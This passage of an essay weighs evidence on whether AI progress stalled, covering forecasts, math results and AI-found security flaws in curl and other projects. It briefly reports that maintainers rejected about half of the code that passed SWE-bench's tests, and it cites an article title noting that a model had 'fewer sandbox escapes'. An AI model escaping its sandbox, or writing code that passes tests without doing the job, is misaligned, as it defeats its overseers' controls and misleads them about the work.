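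Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

The first three rows can't settle the dispute with Valentine, because they use benchmarks to check forecasts about benchmarks. If companies had tuned their models to FrontierMath, the scores would have beaten the forecasts anyway. The last two rows are better evidence because they come from outside the tests, though revenue also depends on prices and on what customers hope to get. Todd adds that AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, as most forecasters expected.

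Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against a stall. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Companies could not have trained their models on the answers to these problems, because nobody had them.

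Results on the tests Valentine preferred also suggest progress. He wrote that he would look almost exclusively at benchmarks like Claude Plays Pokémon, in which models had got stuck because they forgot what they had learned half an hour earlier. GPT-5.6 Sol has since completed a Pokémon game. He also planned to watch how models handled long tasks. *AI 157 burn the boats* reports that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 14.5 hours on METR's main measure of task length, which requires success only half the time.

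So rising scores predicted later performance better than the impression of a stall did. But some practitioners also had the impression that models were improving. After trying OpenAI's first reasoning model in 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao compared working with it to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. He thought one or two more rounds of improvement might be enough to reach the level of a competent one. In the discussion under Valentine's post, someone from a market research firm said that in about six months, language models had gone from being worth an hour's training to automating about half of the firm's work.

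One of Todd's explanations for his low forecasts may also help explain the impression that progress has stalled. He had not fully appreciated that when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Suppose a new model doubles the success rate on a user's hardest tasks from 2% to 4%. In 25 attempts, the user would have a 60% chance of seeing no successes with the old model and a 36% chance with the new one, so many users would notice no change. Three more doublings would raise the rate to 32%, an obvious improvement that the user's honest first impression would not have predicted.

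Later progress does not prove that the models of 2025 were as useful as their scores implied. The best evidence about those models is that developers in METR's 2025 study took longer when they used AI, and that maintainers later rejected about half of the code that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Valentine may have judged the models he had correctly but misjudged what the next ones would do.

### Finding security flaws

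Valentine's own field is a fairer test of his complaint than mathematics. An unusually good record comes from Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet that runs on billions of devices. He has written about AI-made reports of security flaws as they arrived, and he is hard to impress.

In *A new breed of analyzers* (2025), Stenberg described a list of over 200 potential problems that the researcher Joshua Rogers had found, mostly with the tool from Valentine's company, ZeroPath. The project already ran many older analyzers and fixed everything they reported. Its developers merged about 50 fixes from the list, and few of the other items were complete mistakes. Stenberg called the new tools an "evolutionary step" rather than a revolution.

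This happened about half a year after Valentine's post, but it doesn't refute him. He had said his scanner was improving because of ordinary engineering, and the curl results don't show how much the models contributed.

Anthropic's Mythos was released with much bolder claims but impressed people less at first. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that it found a single vulnerability in curl. Stenberg concluded that the excitement was mainly marketing and said he had seen no evidence that Mythos was notably better than earlier tools. But other AI tools had already checked curl's roughly 180,000 lines of code. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) reports that Mozilla had shipped 271 fixes based on Mythos's findings in one version of Firefox in April. pancake maintains radare2, a software analysis program of over a million lines, and received 372 reports from Anthropic's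 free scanning service in autumn 2026, none of which looked like a false alarm. Stenberg's impression may have been accurate for curl, but it was a poor guide to what Mythos would find elsewhere.

Even in curl, flaws remained after tools stopped finding them. In August 2026, Stenberg wrote that Mythos and OpenAI's tool could find nothing more. Within days, the security company AISLE found six more vulnerabilities, according to Fort in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. Fort works for AISLE, which sells a competing product. In October, the project brought forward a release to fix 22 vulnerabilities, one of them significant (*Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, 2026).

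By November, Stenberg had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in curl that year. He said that the invented reports that used to waste his time had practically disappeared since spring, and that he now had too many good ones. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, he wrote that Anthropic's scanning service had claimed 45 vulnerabilities and the developers had agreed with five. Of the rest, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards.

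So 41 of the 45 reports identified something real, but only 11% were right that it was a vulnerability. The project had recently raised its standard for that label, which explains part of the difference. Still, this resembles Valentine's 2025 complaint that models kept reporting merely possible flaws as dangerous. Karpathy's argument may explain why models improved so much more at finding bugs than at judging how dangerous they are. A program can check whether a bug makes curl crash, so companies can train models to find such bugs. It is much harder to check automatically whether the bug would ever hurt a user, because that takes judgement.

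Models also still miss a lot. In *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*, Mitchell (2026) reports that the security company Echo had three models examine the same three open-source projects. After Echo removed duplicates and false alarms, 121 potential issues remained. Of these, 100 were each found by only one model, 20 by two models, and one by all three.

Ecologists use a formula for estimating how many species a survey has missed, and it applies here too. If n surveys find S species in all, of which a appear in only one survey and b in exactly two, the true number is at least about

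S + ((n − 1)/n) × a²/(2b).

With three models, this gives 121 + (2/3) × 100²/40, or about 288 issues. The three models would then have found at most 42% of them. If some of the 100 are false alarms that Echo failed to remove, the estimate is too high. Anthropic has since released Mythos 5.2, which it says is better at finding vulnerabilities (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

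Because the models found such different flaws, two companies that each try them on one program could easily disagree about which is best. Neither company's result would show that a general security benchmark was wrong.

### Valentine's bet

Valentine was also willing to bet that the first model to score close to the maximum on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from specialists in many fields, would still be "unemployable as a software engineer". Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, which is high but not close to the maximum, so the bet is still open.

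Whether Valentine wins will depend on what "unemployable" means. If a model counts as employable when people pay for code it writes, Valentine has little chance. Stenberg describes a project in which AI agents rewrote curl in the programming language Rust in a few weeks for a reported $8,600, turning 185,000 lines of code into 340,000.

But an engineer's job also includes deciding what to fix next, dealing with users, and keeping a program working for years. Stenberg points out that the agents had a finished program to copy and thousands of tests to check their work against. While the agents were converting curl to Rust, curl's developers merged a little over 200 bug fixes that the Rust version did not have.
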